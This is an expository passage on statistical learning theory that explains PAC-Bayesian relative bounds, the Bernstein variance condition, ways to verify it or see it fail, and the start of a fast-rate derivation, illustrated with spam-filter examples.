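# The Bernstein condition in statistical learning, and PAC-Bayesian relative bounds with and without it

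## What a PAC-Bayesian relative bound compares

Statistical learning theory studies how well a predictor chosen using a sample of data will do on new data from the same source. Its central results are generalisation bounds, which are inequalities that limit the error on new data in terms of quantities such as the error on the sample and the sample size. They hold with a high probability that the analyst sets. PAC-Bayesian bounds, which go back to work by David McAllester in the late 1990s, apply to a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) A PAC-Bayesian relative bound limits how much worse the distribution does on new data than one fixed predictor, usually the best in the class under study.

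That difference is often much easier to estimate than either error alone. A bound on it shrinks as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the variance of the difference. Much of the theory relies on the Bernstein condition, under which that variance is small whenever the mean is small.

### Losses, risks and the comparator

In spam filtering, each observation is a message with its correct label, and a predictor θ is a rule that marks messages as spam or not spam. The loss of θ on a message is 1 if the rule gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The theory below also covers graded losses between 0 and 1. The risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a new message. It depends on the distribution that messages come from, which is unknown, so we can't compute it. We can compute the empirical risk r(θ), which is the average loss on a sample of n messages drawn independently from that distribution.

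The comparator θ* is the baseline for judging the other predictors. It is normally the predictor with the lowest risk in the class, and it is usually unknown. The excess loss X of a predictor θ on a message is the loss of θ minus the loss of θ* on that message. The excess risk is the mean of X, R(θ) − R(θ*).

Suppose the sample has ten messages, θ mislabels messages 2, 3 and 7, and θ* mislabels messages 3 and 9. Their empirical risks are 0.3 and 0.2. The excess loss is +1 on messages 2 and 7, −1 on message 9, and 0 on the other seven, including message 3, which both rules mislabel. It averages 0.1, the difference between the two empirical risks. The excess loss on a single message can be negative even when θ* is the best predictor in the class, which guarantees that the excess risk is at least zero.

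Terminology varies between papers. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) and *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) use "excess loss" for a difference of expected losses, which this report calls excess risk. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) uses "comparator" differently, for a function that measures the discrepancy between training loss and population loss.

### The basic PAC-Bayesian bound

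The empirical risk r(θ) is an unbiased estimate of R(θ) when the rule is fixed before seeing the data, but it tends to be too low when the same data are used to select the rule. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be chosen. A bound therefore needs a correction that grows with the richness of the set of candidate rules. For M rules, the standard correction grows with ln M. This is infinite when there are infinitely many rules, so PAC-Bayesian theory uses a distance between two distributions instead.

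One of these is the prior π, a distribution over predictors that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The other is the posterior ρ, which may depend on the data in any way at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved:

KL(ρ‖π) = the average, over θ drawn from ρ, of ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)).

The divergence is zero when ρ equals π. If the prior spreads its mass evenly over M rules and the posterior puts all its mass on one of them, the divergence is ln M, so the old correction is a special case. The divergence is infinite if the posterior puts mass where the prior has none.

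Write R(ρ) and r(ρ) for the averages of R and r over predictors drawn from ρ. The basic bound goes back to work by Olivier Catoni in 2004, and it is the first PAC-Bayesian bound that Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves. Fix a number λ > 0 and a failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + λ/(8n) + D/λ, where D = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ).

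Because the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, it also holds for whichever one the data suggest.

The first term on the right is the error on the sample. The term λ/(8n) allows for sampling noise. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the loss, so it is as large for a rule that almost never errs as for one that guesses. The term D/λ accounts for choosing ρ after seeing the data and for the confidence level. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only about 2.3 to D, but moving ρ far from the prior can increase D a lot.

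A larger λ makes the last term smaller and the noise allowance bigger. The two are equal at λ = √(8nD), where they sum to √(D/(2n)). Since D depends on the posterior and λ must be chosen before the data arrive, an analyst can usually only approximate this value of λ.

For fixed π and λ, one posterior makes the right-hand side as small as possible. This is the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to π(θ)·exp(−λr(θ)). At λ = 0 it is simply the prior, and as λ grows it concentrates on the rules with the fewest errors on the sample. The form comes from statistical physics, where the same expression describes particles at a given temperature, hence the name inverse temperature for λ. (Some authors parametrise by the temperature itself, so their λ is 1/λ here.)

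*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two predictors and 500 observations. One predictor makes no error on the sample, the other errs half the time, and the prior gives each a weight of one half. With λ = 100 and δ = 0.05, the Gibbs posterior puts practically all its mass on the good predictor, so r(ρ) is close to zero. The noise allowance is 100/4000 = 0.025. The complexity D is ln 2 + ln 20, about 3.7, which adds 3.7/100 = 0.037. The bound is therefore about 0.062, well below the prior's average empirical risk of 0.25.

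Another prior in the same setting puts all its mass on a single predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1. The posterior must then equal the prior, so the KL divergence is zero, yet the bound is 0.155. A prior with a lower average empirical risk can give a worse guarantee, because the guarantee depends on whether the prior puts some mass on very good predictors.

### Why subtracting the comparator helps

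Now let two filters, θ and θ*, each mislabel 20% of all messages, and let their verdicts differ on only 2%. With two possible labels, exactly one of the filters is wrong whenever they disagree. That fixes the whole picture:

| On a given message | Share of messages | Excess loss X |
|---|---|---|
| both filters are right | 79% | 0 |
| both filters are wrong | 19% | 0 |
| only θ is wrong | 1% | +1 |
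| only θ* is wrong | 1% | −1 |

Each filter's loss has variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The excess loss has mean zero and variance 0.02, an eighth of that. On a sample of 10,000 messages, the empirical risk of each filter has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, while the difference between the two has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Most of the noise in an empirical risk comes from the number of hard messages in the sample. Hard messages raise both filters' empirical risks equally, so their number cancels in the difference.

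The cancellation occurs only when both filters are tested on the same messages. If each filter ran on its own sample of 10,000 messages, the variances would add up to 0.32 and the standard error of the difference would be 0.57 points, four times as large as in the paired comparison. Each filter would then need sixteen times as many messages to match the paired comparison's precision.

Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, justifies relative bounds on the grounds that a difference in risks can fluctuate much less than a single risk. He had introduced such bounds in his doctoral thesis a few years earlier, and Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, credits him with starting the subject. Catoni works with the same three-valued variable as in the table, whose second moment is the frequency with which exactly one of the two rules errs. He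 observes that an analysis based only on the variance of each rule's own loss becomes less accurate when even the best rule has a risk well above zero, as both filters here do.

Subtracting the losses does not by itself tighten the basic bound, because the excess loss runs from −1 to 1, an interval twice as long as the loss's, and Hoeffding's inequality depends on the square of that length. Putting X into the basic bound would raise the noise term from λ/(8n) to λ/(2n). *Recursive PAC-Bayes* notes that benefiting from the small variance requires an inequality that takes variance into account. Audibert's relative bound does so. When λ is small compared with n, its noise term is roughly λ/(2n) times the mean squared difference of the losses. For the two filters, that is 0.01·λ/n, compared with 0.125·λ/n in the basic bound.

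A relative bound can tightly limit the gap in error rate between the chosen filter and the best filter in the class, but it gives little information about how many messages the chosen filter will get wrong. Catoni notes that no method can estimate R(ρ) to a higher order of precision than √(R(ρ)/n), which is about 0.45 percentage points for a 20% error rate and 10,000 messages. A relative bound is therefore the one to use when deciding whether a candidate should replace an existing filter, but certifying an error rate requires a direct bound.

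### Three things that go by the name "relative"

A PAC-Bayesian relative bound is a bound on the excess risk, R(ρ) − R(θ*), whose right-hand side goes to zero as the sample grows. Catoni uses the term this way, and Alquier traces the name to the "relative losses", the differences ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ), where ℓ is the loss on one observation. The proof applies its concentration inequality to these differences. Two other kinds of result have similar names or formulas, and both can contain a 1/n where an excess-risk bound would not.

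Relative deviation bounds belong to the tradition of Vapnik and Chervonenkis. They involve no comparator. They control the gap between a predictor's own risk and its own empirical risk after dividing by the square root of the risk, that is, (R(θ) − r(θ))/√R(θ). A 0–1 loss with a small mean R has a variance close to R, so the division is, as *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) points out, much like dividing by a standard deviation. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, supply full proofs, some of which earlier accounts had left incomplete. One consequence is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

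R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + 2√(r(θ)·V/n) + 4V/n.

Here V is ln(4/δ) plus the logarithm of the expected number of distinct ways the class can label 2n points. For a classifier with no errors on the sample, the middle term vanishes and the bound is of order 1/n, up to the slow growth of V. For a filter with 20% errors, the middle term dominates, no matter how closely that filter agrees with a better one.

The remaining kind is the nonexact oracle inequality, which has the form

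R(θ̂) ≤ (1 + ε)·R(θ*) + remainder,

where θ̂ is the predictor that the data select and ε is a positive constant. With ε = 0 the inequality is exact and amounts to an excess-risk bound. Lecué and Mendelson (2012), in *General nonexact oracle inequalities for classes with a subexponential envelope*, show how much the small factor can buy. In bounded regression with squared loss and M candidate functions, picking the function with the lowest empirical risk gives a nonexact inequality with a remainder of order (ln M)/(εn). For some sets of M functions, the same procedure cannot satisfy an exact inequality with a remainder better than a constant times √((ln M)/n).

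The two inequalities require different variances to be small. The nonexact inequality needs only that the second moment of the losses be no larger than their mean, which always holds for losses between 0 and 1 because squaring such a number cannot increase it. An exact inequality with a 1/n remainder relies on a similar relation for the excess losses, which can fail. *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (2017) states that, under mild conditions, the factor above 1 gives the same rates as if the Bernstein condition held. Cortes and colleagues derive a similar inequality from their deviation bounds, with a factor 1 + v on the empirical risk and a remainder of order 1/n, which helps explain why readers confuse the families of bounds.

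The factor adds ε times the risk of θ* to the bound on the excess risk, and for a fixed ε this term does not shrink with more data. If the best filter errs on 20% of messages and ε is 0.1, the inequality allows an excess risk of two percentage points at any sample size. Letting ε shrink as n grows does not restore the fast rate, because the remainder has ε in its denominator. When θ* makes no errors, the added term is zero and a nonexact inequality is as good as an exact one. With noisy labels, a 1/n remainder in a nonexact inequality is not evidence that the excess risk falls like 1/n.

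### Slow and fast rates

A bound has a slow rate if it shrinks like 1/√n and a fast rate if it shrinks like 1/n. Halving a slow bound therefore takes four times the sample, compared with twice the sample for a fast one. Suppose the prior gives a thousand filters equal weight, the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, and δ is 5%. Then D is about 9.9, and with 10,000 messages and the best λ the basic bound adds 2.2 percentage points to the empirical risk. Reducing this to 1.1 points takes 40,000 messages, and reducing it to 0.22 points takes a million. A fast bound that also added 2.2 points at 10,000 messages would need 20,000 and 100,000 for the same reductions. When a person has to label each observation, this difference can determine whether a study is affordable.

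The two filters show why pairing the losses does not by itself give a fast rate. The standard error of their difference is √(0.02/n), which is small but still falls only like 1/√n. The filters are equally accurate, so their excess risk is zero, but their excess loss still varies because they make different errors. A fast rate requires the variance of the excess loss to shrink to zero as a predictor's risk approaches that of θ*, and the definitions do not guarantee this.

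## Checking whether the variance condition holds

The Bernstein condition requires the mean square of the excess loss to shrink as the mean excess loss shrinks. This rules out pairs of predictors like the two spam filters, which have equal risks but make different errors, and pairs that come close to this. Whether the condition holds depends on the loss, the class of predictors and the distribution of the data together.

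### The condition and its exponent

With the lowest-risk predictor in the class as the comparator θ*, the class satisfies a Bernstein condition with constant K and exponent β if the excess loss X of every θ in it satisfies

E[X²] ≤ K·(E[X])^β, with 0 ≤ β ≤ 1.

The same K and β must work for all predictors. Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson gave the condition this form in 2006, and van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015) restate it with β > 0 in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*. Others, including van der Laan (2026) in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, put the variance of X on the left. The variance is E[X²] − (E[X])², so it is never larger than the mean square. For losses in [0,1], the excess risk lies between 0 and 1, so (E[X])² ≤ (E[X])^β, and replacing the variance with the mean square raises K by at most 1.

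The exponent β controls how quickly the mean squared excess loss must shrink as the excess risk shrinks. For a predictor with an excess risk of one percentage point, the mean squared excess loss is at most K/100 if β = 1, but can be as large as K/10 if β = 1/2. A condition with a larger β implies the condition with any smaller β and the same K, again because the excess risk is at most 1. At β = 0 the right-hand side is K, so the condition holds with K = 1 for every class and every distribution, because X lies between −1 and 1. Only the slow rate follows from it in that case. For β between 0 and 1, van Erven and colleagues obtain rates of order n^(−1/(2−β)), which is n^(−2/3) for β = 1/2 and 1/n for β = 1.

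Some papers use κ = 1/β in place of β. Alquier writes the right-hand side as K·(E[X])^(1/κ) with κ ≥ 1, so κ = 1 is the best case and a large κ imposes almost no condition.

The constant K depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by a number s multiplies E[X²] by s² and E[X] by s, so for β = 1 it multiplies K by s. A constant for losses in [0,4] must therefore be divided by 4 before it is used in a formula for losses in [0,1].

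The idea comes from classification. In 1999 Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov studied problems in which the label is close to a coin toss for only a few observations, and in 2004 Tsybakov showed that such a margin condition gives rates faster than 1/√n. His result requires the best possible classifier to belong to the class. Van Erven and colleagues explain that Bartlett and Mendelson's condition drops this requirement and covers any bounded loss. In *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021), Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy trace a similarly general assumption to earlier work by Pascal Massart.

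### Two inequalities that give the constant

Most proofs of the condition with β = 1 go through a distance d between θ and θ*, and consist of two inequalities:

E[X²] ≤ a·d² and E[X] ≥ c·d².

Combining the two inequalities gives K = a/c. Van der Laan states this as a lemma, with the variance on the left. The first inequality means that similar predictors have similar losses, and it usually follows from the form of the loss alone. The second is harder to check because it requires the risk to rise at least quadratically as a predictor moves away from θ*. This can fail if the risk has a flat bottom or a second low point elsewhere.

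The parameter κ measures this flatness. If the risk rises only like c·d^(2κ), then d² ≤ (E[X]/c)^(1/κ), and the condition holds with β = 1/κ and K = a/c^(1/κ). For example, if the risk rises like the fourth power of the distance, then κ = 2 and β = 1/2.

### A comparator with zero loss

The variance condition can be checked without a distance if θ* has zero loss on every observation. X is then the loss of θ, which lies between 0 and 1, so E[X²] ≤ E[X] and the condition holds with K = 1. This argument applies to any loss with values in [0,1], including the 0–1 loss. For losses in [0,C], Alquier gives K = C, which agrees with the rule for rescaling.

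This is also the oldest case. Van Erven and colleagues note that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis gave a bound of order 1/n for it in their 1974 book, compared with 1/√n when every rule in the class makes some errors.

A comparator with a small but positive risk almost satisfies the condition. Since |X| is at most the sum of the two losses,

E[X²] ≤ E|X| ≤ R(θ) + R(θ*) = E[X] + 2R(θ*).

For a filter that errs on one message in a thousand, the extra term is 0.002. It is harmless while the excess risks of interest are well above 0.002, but it does not shrink as the sample grows, so it eventually dominates. *A Statistical Learning Assessment of Huber Regression* (2020) also uses a condition with an additive term, for the Huber loss, which treats small errors quadratically and large errors linearly. The ordinary condition is difficult to establish for this loss, and the paper's relaxed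 version adds a term g(σ) that depends on the scale parameter σ.

### Classification with noisy labels

Let p(x) be the probability that a message with content x is spam. The Bayes classifier marks x as spam when p(x) is above one half, and no rule has a lower risk. It errs on x with probability min(p(x), 1 − p(x)), which is the label noise at x. The margin at x is |2p(x) − 1|, which is 1 when the content determines the label and 0 when both labels are equally likely.

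Suppose that θ* is the Bayes classifier and that the margin is at least h > 0 everywhere. As with the two filters, X² is 1 on the messages where the verdicts of θ and θ* differ and 0 on the rest:

E[X²] = P(θ and θ* disagree).

Now fix a content x on which they disagree. The comparator picks the more probable label, so X is +1 with the larger of the two probabilities and −1 with the smaller. Its mean at x is the difference between them, which is the margin. Averaging over x gives

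E[X] = E[margin × 1(θ and θ* disagree)] ≥ h·P(θ and θ* disagree) = h·E[X²],

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Hence the condition holds with β = 1 and K = 1/h. Alquier attributes the result to Mammen and Tsybakov and describes K only as some constant that depends on the distance between p(x) and one half. That distance is h/2 in the notation here.

| Largest label noise | h | K |
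|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 5 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 50 |

Moderate label noise increases the constant K only slightly. With 10% noise on every message, K is a quarter larger than with perfect labels, even though no classifier can then have a risk below 10%. The condition is therefore much weaker than requiring a comparator with zero loss. If the noise is the same on every message, the inequality above becomes an equality, so no smaller K works.

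A positive lower bound on the margin often goes by the name of the Massart condition. The Mammen–Tsybakov condition is weaker, because it allows the margin to come arbitrarily close to zero as long as this is rare. It requires constants C and q > 0 such that

P(margin ≤ t) ≤ C·t^q for every t > 0.

The exponent β follows from a short calculation. Write u for the probability that θ and θ* disagree. At most C·t^q of this probability lies on messages with a margin below t, and the rest contributes at least t times its probability to the excess risk. So E[X] ≥ t·(u − C·t^q) for every t. Choosing t so that C·t^q = u/2 gives E[X] ≥ (u/2)·(u/(2C))^(1/q), and solving for u = E[X²] gives

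E[X²] ≤ 2·C^(1/(1+q))·(E[X])^(q/(1+q)).

The exponent is β = q/(1+q), which matches the relation q = β/(1 − β) given by van Erven and colleagues. For example, if the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then C = q = 1, and the condition holds with β = 1/2 and K = 2.

Both derivations need θ* to be the Bayes classifier, so low noise doesn't help if the class doesn't contain that classifier. Suppose a message is spam exactly when its length exceeds some cutoff, and 51% of messages exceed it. There is no label noise, so h = 1. If the class contains only the rules "mark everything" and "mark nothing", their risks are 49% and 51%, but they disagree on every message. Then E[X²] = 1 and E[X] = 0.02, so K = 50. Inferring K = 1 from the clean labels would make K too small by a factor of 50.

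### Squared loss on a convex class

In regression with squared loss, assuming that the class is convex can replace assumptions about the noise. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For example, the linear functions with coefficients in a given ball form a convex class, but a list of ten fitted models does not.

Lecué (2013), in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, gives the standard derivation. Let the outcomes Y and all predictions f(x) lie between −B and B, and let f* be the function with the lowest risk in the class. The excess loss factorises:

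X = (Y − f)² − (Y − f*)² = (f* − f)·(2Y − f − f*).

The second factor is at most 4B in absolute value, so E[X²] ≤ 16B²·E[(f − f*)²]. This is the first of the two inequalities, with a = 16B² and d² equal to the mean squared difference between predictions.

For the second inequality, expand the excess risk around f*:

E[X] = E[(f − f*)²] − 2·E[(Y − f*)(f − f*)].

Convexity makes the last expectation zero or negative. To see this, move a small step t from f* towards f. The new function f* + t(f − f*) still belongs to the class, so its risk is at least that of f*, which means that

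t²·E[(f − f*)²] − 2t·E[(Y − f*)(f − f*)] ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives E[(Y − f*)(f − f*)] ≤ 0. Therefore E[X] ≥ E[(f − f*)²], so c = 1 and K = 16B².

The losses here range up to 4B², so setting B = 1/2 puts them in [0,1]. K is then 4, the value that Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) quote for squared loss on that scale in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*. The condition holds with this constant for every distribution of the data within the stated range, even if the class does not contain the true regression function, which is the mean of Y given x.

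If the class contains the regression function, K can be smaller. The error Y − f* then averages to zero at each x, so the mean of (2Y − f − f*)² at x is four times the variance of Y plus (f* − f)². If that variance is at most σ², we can take K = 4σ² + 4B². For B = 1/2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, this is 1.04, about a quarter of the general value.

### Lipschitz and strongly convex losses

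The same approach works for other losses that curve upwards in the parameter. Let θ be a vector of parameters from a convex set. The loss is L-Lipschitz if changing θ by some distance changes the loss on any observation by at most L times that distance. It is μ-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as the quadratic (μ/2)·‖θ‖², or in symbols, if for every t between 0 and 1

ℓ(tθ + (1 − t)θ*) ≤ t·ℓ(θ) + (1 − t)·ℓ(θ*) − (μ/2)·t(1 − t)·‖θ − θ*‖².

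The Lipschitz property gives E[X²] ≤ L²·‖θ − θ*‖² at once. For the other inequality, take expectations in the formula for strong convexity. The point on the left belongs to the parameter set, so its risk is at least R(θ*). After subtracting R(θ*) from both sides and dividing by t, we have

E[X] ≥ (μ/2)·(1 − t)·‖θ − θ*‖².

Letting t go to zero gives c = μ/2 and so K = 2L²/μ, the constant in Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy. Alquier, following a proof by Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe, gets 4L²/μ, which he writes as 4L²α with α = 1/μ. That proof uses only the midpoint t = 1/2, which makes the constant twice as large but needs a weaker assumption on the class. According to *Chaining Bounds for Empirical Risk Minimization* (2016), the inequality R(θ*) ≤ R((θ + θ*)/2) is enough, and it also holds on a non-convex class if θ* has the lowest risk of all functions.

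As a check, when the constant prediction θ and the outcome Y both lie in [0,1], the squared loss (Y − θ)² has L = 2 and μ = 2, so K = 2·4/2 = 4, as before.

The curvature is only needed in the risk. In linear regression, the loss on one observation is not strongly convex, because it stays the same when the coefficients change without changing that observation's prediction. The risk can still be strongly convex if the inputs vary in all directions. Van der Laan points out that a ridge penalty can supply curvature when the risk is convex but too flat. Adding (μ/2)·‖θ‖² to the loss makes it μ-strongly convex, but the comparator becomes the minimiser of the penalised risk, and a small μ makes the constant K large (K = 200 when L = 1 and μ = 0.01).

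The distribution of Y can make the risk curved even when the loss is piecewise linear. Under the absolute loss |Y − θ|, the best constant prediction is the median of Y. If Y has a density of at least c across [0,1], the excess risk of θ is at least c times its squared distance from the median. The excess loss is at most the distance itself in absolute value, so its second moment is at most 1/c times the excess risk, and the condition holds with K = 1/c. If Y is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, every constant between 0 and 1 has a risk of one half. The condition then fails because the excess risk is zero while the excess loss still varies.

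### How the condition fails

The simplest failure involves two predictors and a biased coin. Let Y be 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and 0 otherwise, and let the class contain only the constant predictions 0 and 1, with 0–1 loss. For ε > 0 the comparator is the constant 1. The excess loss of the constant 0 is +1 when Y = 1 and −1 when Y = 0, so

E[X²] = 1, E[X] = (1/2 + ε) − (1/2 − ε) = 2ε, and therefore K = 1/(2ε).

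The constant is 10 for ε = 0.05, 50 for ε = 0.01 and 500 for ε = 0.001. A smaller exponent makes the constant grow more slowly but does not stop the growth. With β = 1/2, the constant has to be 1/√(2ε), which is about 22 for ε = 0.001. At ε = 0, the mean is zero but the mean square is still 1, so no constant works for any β > 0.

So the condition holds for each fixed ε above zero. More generally, any finite class with a single best predictor satisfies it with β = 1 and a constant K no larger than 1 divided by the gap between the two lowest risks. This guarantee is weak because K multiplies the 1/n term in a fast bound. With 500 observations and K = 500, that term equals 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. To be useful, the condition must hold with a moderate K for all the distributions the analyst considers possible. No such K exists for the family of coins with ε near zero, and no learning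 method can improve on the slow rate for all of them.

Squared and higher-power losses behave in the same way near a tie. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) cites a result of Mendelson for the losses |y − ŷ|^p with p ≥ 2. When a distribution has several risk minimisers, there is a sequence of distributions that approaches it as the sample size n grows, and along which empirical risk minimisation learns only at a slow rate. The constants in the best known fast-rate bounds go to infinity as the distributions approach the tie.

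For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues prove that near-ties of this kind are the only way to lose the condition entirely. They allow any function of the excess risk that goes to zero with it in place of K·(E[X])^β. Either some such function works, or the class contains a sequence of predictors whose risks approach R(θ*) while the variance of their excess loss stays above a fixed positive number. In the first case the comparator is essentially unique, in the sense that any predictor with nearly the same risk has nearly the same losses. (The proof goes through an equivalent condition on exponential moments, the central condition.)

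Squared loss is no protection if the class is not convex. Take the constants 0 and 1 again, and let Y be any outcome in [0,1] with mean 1/2 + ε and variance σ². The comparator is 1, and the excess loss of the constant 0 is Y² − (Y − 1)² = 2Y − 1. Thus

E[X] = 2ε, E[X²] = 4σ² + 4ε² and K = 2(σ² + ε²)/ε.

For a standard deviation of 0.3 and ε = 0.01, K is about 18, and it grows without limit as ε shrinks. The derivation for convex classes fails here because it takes a step from f* towards f, and the class contains nothing between 1 and 0. Adding all the constants in between brings K back to 4 by changing the comparator to 0.51. The two original predictors differ from each other as much as before, but neither is close to optimal any longer, since both now have excess risks of about 0.25.

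Van Erven and colleagues note that when the class is not convex, empirical risk minimisation has no fast bound that holds for every distribution of the data. A non-convex class may still be adequate for a particular distribution. *Extending the scope of the small-ball method* (2017) gives the example Y = f₀(x) + W, where f₀ belongs to the class and the noise W is independent of x. If W has mean zero, E[(Y − f*)(f − f*)] is zero even if the class is not convex. The earlier example also causes no difficulty when σ = 0, since K is then 2ε.

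With unbounded losses, the condition can fail for a reason unrelated to ties. Van Erven and colleagues estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, using the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The sample mean has an expected excess risk of exactly 1/(2n), which is a fast rate, yet no K satisfies the condition with β = 1. This is because a candidate's mean squared excess loss grows like the fourth power of its distance from the true mean, while its excess risk grows like the square. The failure comes from candidates very far from the true mean, which no sensible method would choose. Restricting the losses to [0,1] removes this problem.

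### Several minimisers

A tie for the lowest risk ruins the ordinary condition even though it makes the learning problem easier, since there are more right answers. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy therefore work with a generalised condition, which they credit to Vladimir Koltchinskii. Let Θ* be the set of all predictors in the class with the lowest risk. The condition requires that for every θ there is some θ′ in Θ*, which may depend on θ, such that

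E[(ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ′))²] ≤ K·(R(θ) − R(θ′)).

The comparator may thus depend on the predictor. With a fair coin, the constants 0 and 1 are both minimisers, and each can serve as its own comparator. Both sides of the inequality are then zero, which is correct because both constants have zero excess risk. But if the probability of Y = 1 moves to 0.501, the constant 1 becomes the only minimiser and K jumps to 500. The generalised condition handles exact ties but does not help with near-ties, which are more likely in real data.

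The generalised form of the condition matters when the minimisers make different predictions that are equally good on average. Redundant parameters alone are not a reason to use it. If two parameter vectors produce the same predictions, their losses agree on every observation, so the ordinary condition can hold with either as the comparator.

One can verify the condition by taking d in the two inequalities to be the distance from θ to the nearest minimiser. If the loss is L-Lipschitz and the risk exceeds its minimum by at least c times the square of that distance, then the condition holds with K = L²/c. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy mention interest in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition as one motive for the generalisation. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition replaces strong convexity with a lower bound on the size of the gradient in terms of the excess risk, and it allows many minimisers.

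Their main theorem concerns uniformly stable algorithms, which are those where replacing one training observation changes the loss on any new observation by at most some γ. For losses in [0,1], empirical risk minimisation with this property has an excess risk of at most a constant times

(γ·ln n + (1 + K)/n)·ln(1/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. In the strongly convex and Lipschitz case this comes to order (ln n)/n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, have since removed the factor ln n.

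Carrying the idea over to a PAC-Bayesian bound takes care, because the minimisers have equal risks but their empirical risks differ by chance, typically by order 1/√n. If the comparator varies with θ, the posterior's average empirical risk has to be nearly as low as the lowest empirical risk among the minimisers. For a finite class, the Gibbs posterior meets this requirement up to a term of order 1/λ, because it minimises the sum of empirical risk and KL(ρ‖π)/λ, but an arbitrary posterior may not.

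### What can be checked in practice

In general, whether the condition holds depends on the unknown distribution of the data, but in some problems it holds for every distribution. One example is squared loss on a convex class with known bounds on outcomes and predictions, where the condition holds with K = 4 after rescaling. Another is a Lipschitz, strongly convex loss on a convex parameter set. In both cases, an analyst can quote the constant without checking the distribution. Grünwald and colleagues also note that their bound for empirical risk minimisation can be computed from the data alone when the best β is known in advance, as it is for bounded squared loss. In classification, the best β is generally unknown, and the bound then can't be computed this way.

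For 0–1 loss, the argument has to come from knowledge of how the labels arise, and both of its parts are easy to get wrong. The first part concerns label noise. The constant 1/h depends on the noisiest messages, whereas label audits usually report an average. Suppose that 20% of messages have labels no better than a coin toss and the rest have perfect labels. Then h is zero and no K follows from it, although the average noise of 10% might suggest K = 1.25. Users who disagree about whether a newsletter is spam add to the noise just as careless annotators do. The second part is that the class contains the Bayes classifier, or at least that no classifier in the class performs nearly as well as the best one while predicting differently. A flexible class makes this more plausible but increases the complexity D.

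Estimating K from the sample instead, as the ratio of the average of X² to the average of X, is unreliable. The comparator is unknown, and even if it were known, the coin example shows that sampling error would remain a problem. On 10,000 tosses the average of X has a standard error of 0.01, so samples of this size will rarely distinguish a coin with 2ε = 0.005, which has K = 200, from a fair coin, which has no finite K. The ratio is informative for predictors whose excess risk is well above 1/√n, but a fast rate is a claim about predictors with much smaller excess risk.

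Data can, however, provide evidence against a proposed constant K. Suppose that two classifiers each have an excess risk of at most s. Under the condition with β = 1, each disagrees with θ* on at most a fraction K·s of messages, so they disagree with each other on at most 2K·s. If their observed disagreement rate is u, then K ≥ u/(2s), up to sampling error in u. A slow-rate bound can provide s because it does not require the variance condition. For example, if s is two percentage points and the classifiers disagree on 10% of messages, K is at least 2.5. In that case, either some messages have label noise of 30% or more, or the class does not contain the Bayes classifier. A low disagreement rate is much weaker evidence for a proposed K, because the condition must hold for every predictor in the class and the test compares only two.

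## Deriving the fast bound when the condition holds

Suppose that the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and a constant K of at least 1/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ 2·[r(ρ) − r(θ*) + 2KD/n].

The proof resembles that of the basic bound, but it uses the excess loss X instead of the loss and replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that involves E[X²]. The requirement K ≥ 1/2 is mild, because a class that satisfies the condition with a smaller constant also satisfies it with K = 1/2.

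### Bounding an exponential moment

A poor predictor can look good on a sample by luck, when its observed excess losses average less than their expected value. The proof therefore studies E[exp(−tX)] for t > 0, which gives the most weight to very negative values of the excess loss X.

Let g(u) = (e^u − 1 − u)/u², with g(0) = 1/2. By this definition e^u = 1 + u + u²·g(u), and g increases with u. Now put u = −tX. Since X is at least −1, u is at most t, so g(u) ≤ g(t). Taking expectations gives

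E[exp(−tX)] ≤ 1 − t·E[X] + t²g(t)·E[X²].

The Bernstein condition allows us to replace E[X²] by K·E[X]:

E[exp(−tX)] ≤ 1 − c·t·E[X] ≤ exp(−c·t·E[X]), where c = 1 − K·t·g(t).

This replacement yields the fast rate. Without it, the variance term can stay positive even when the excess risk is zero, and the only way to make it small is to choose a small t, which increases the weight on the complexity D, as the later steps show. After the replacement, the variance term is a fraction of the excess risk and only lowers the coefficient of E[X] from 1 to c. As long as c is positive, t can stay fixed as the sample grows.

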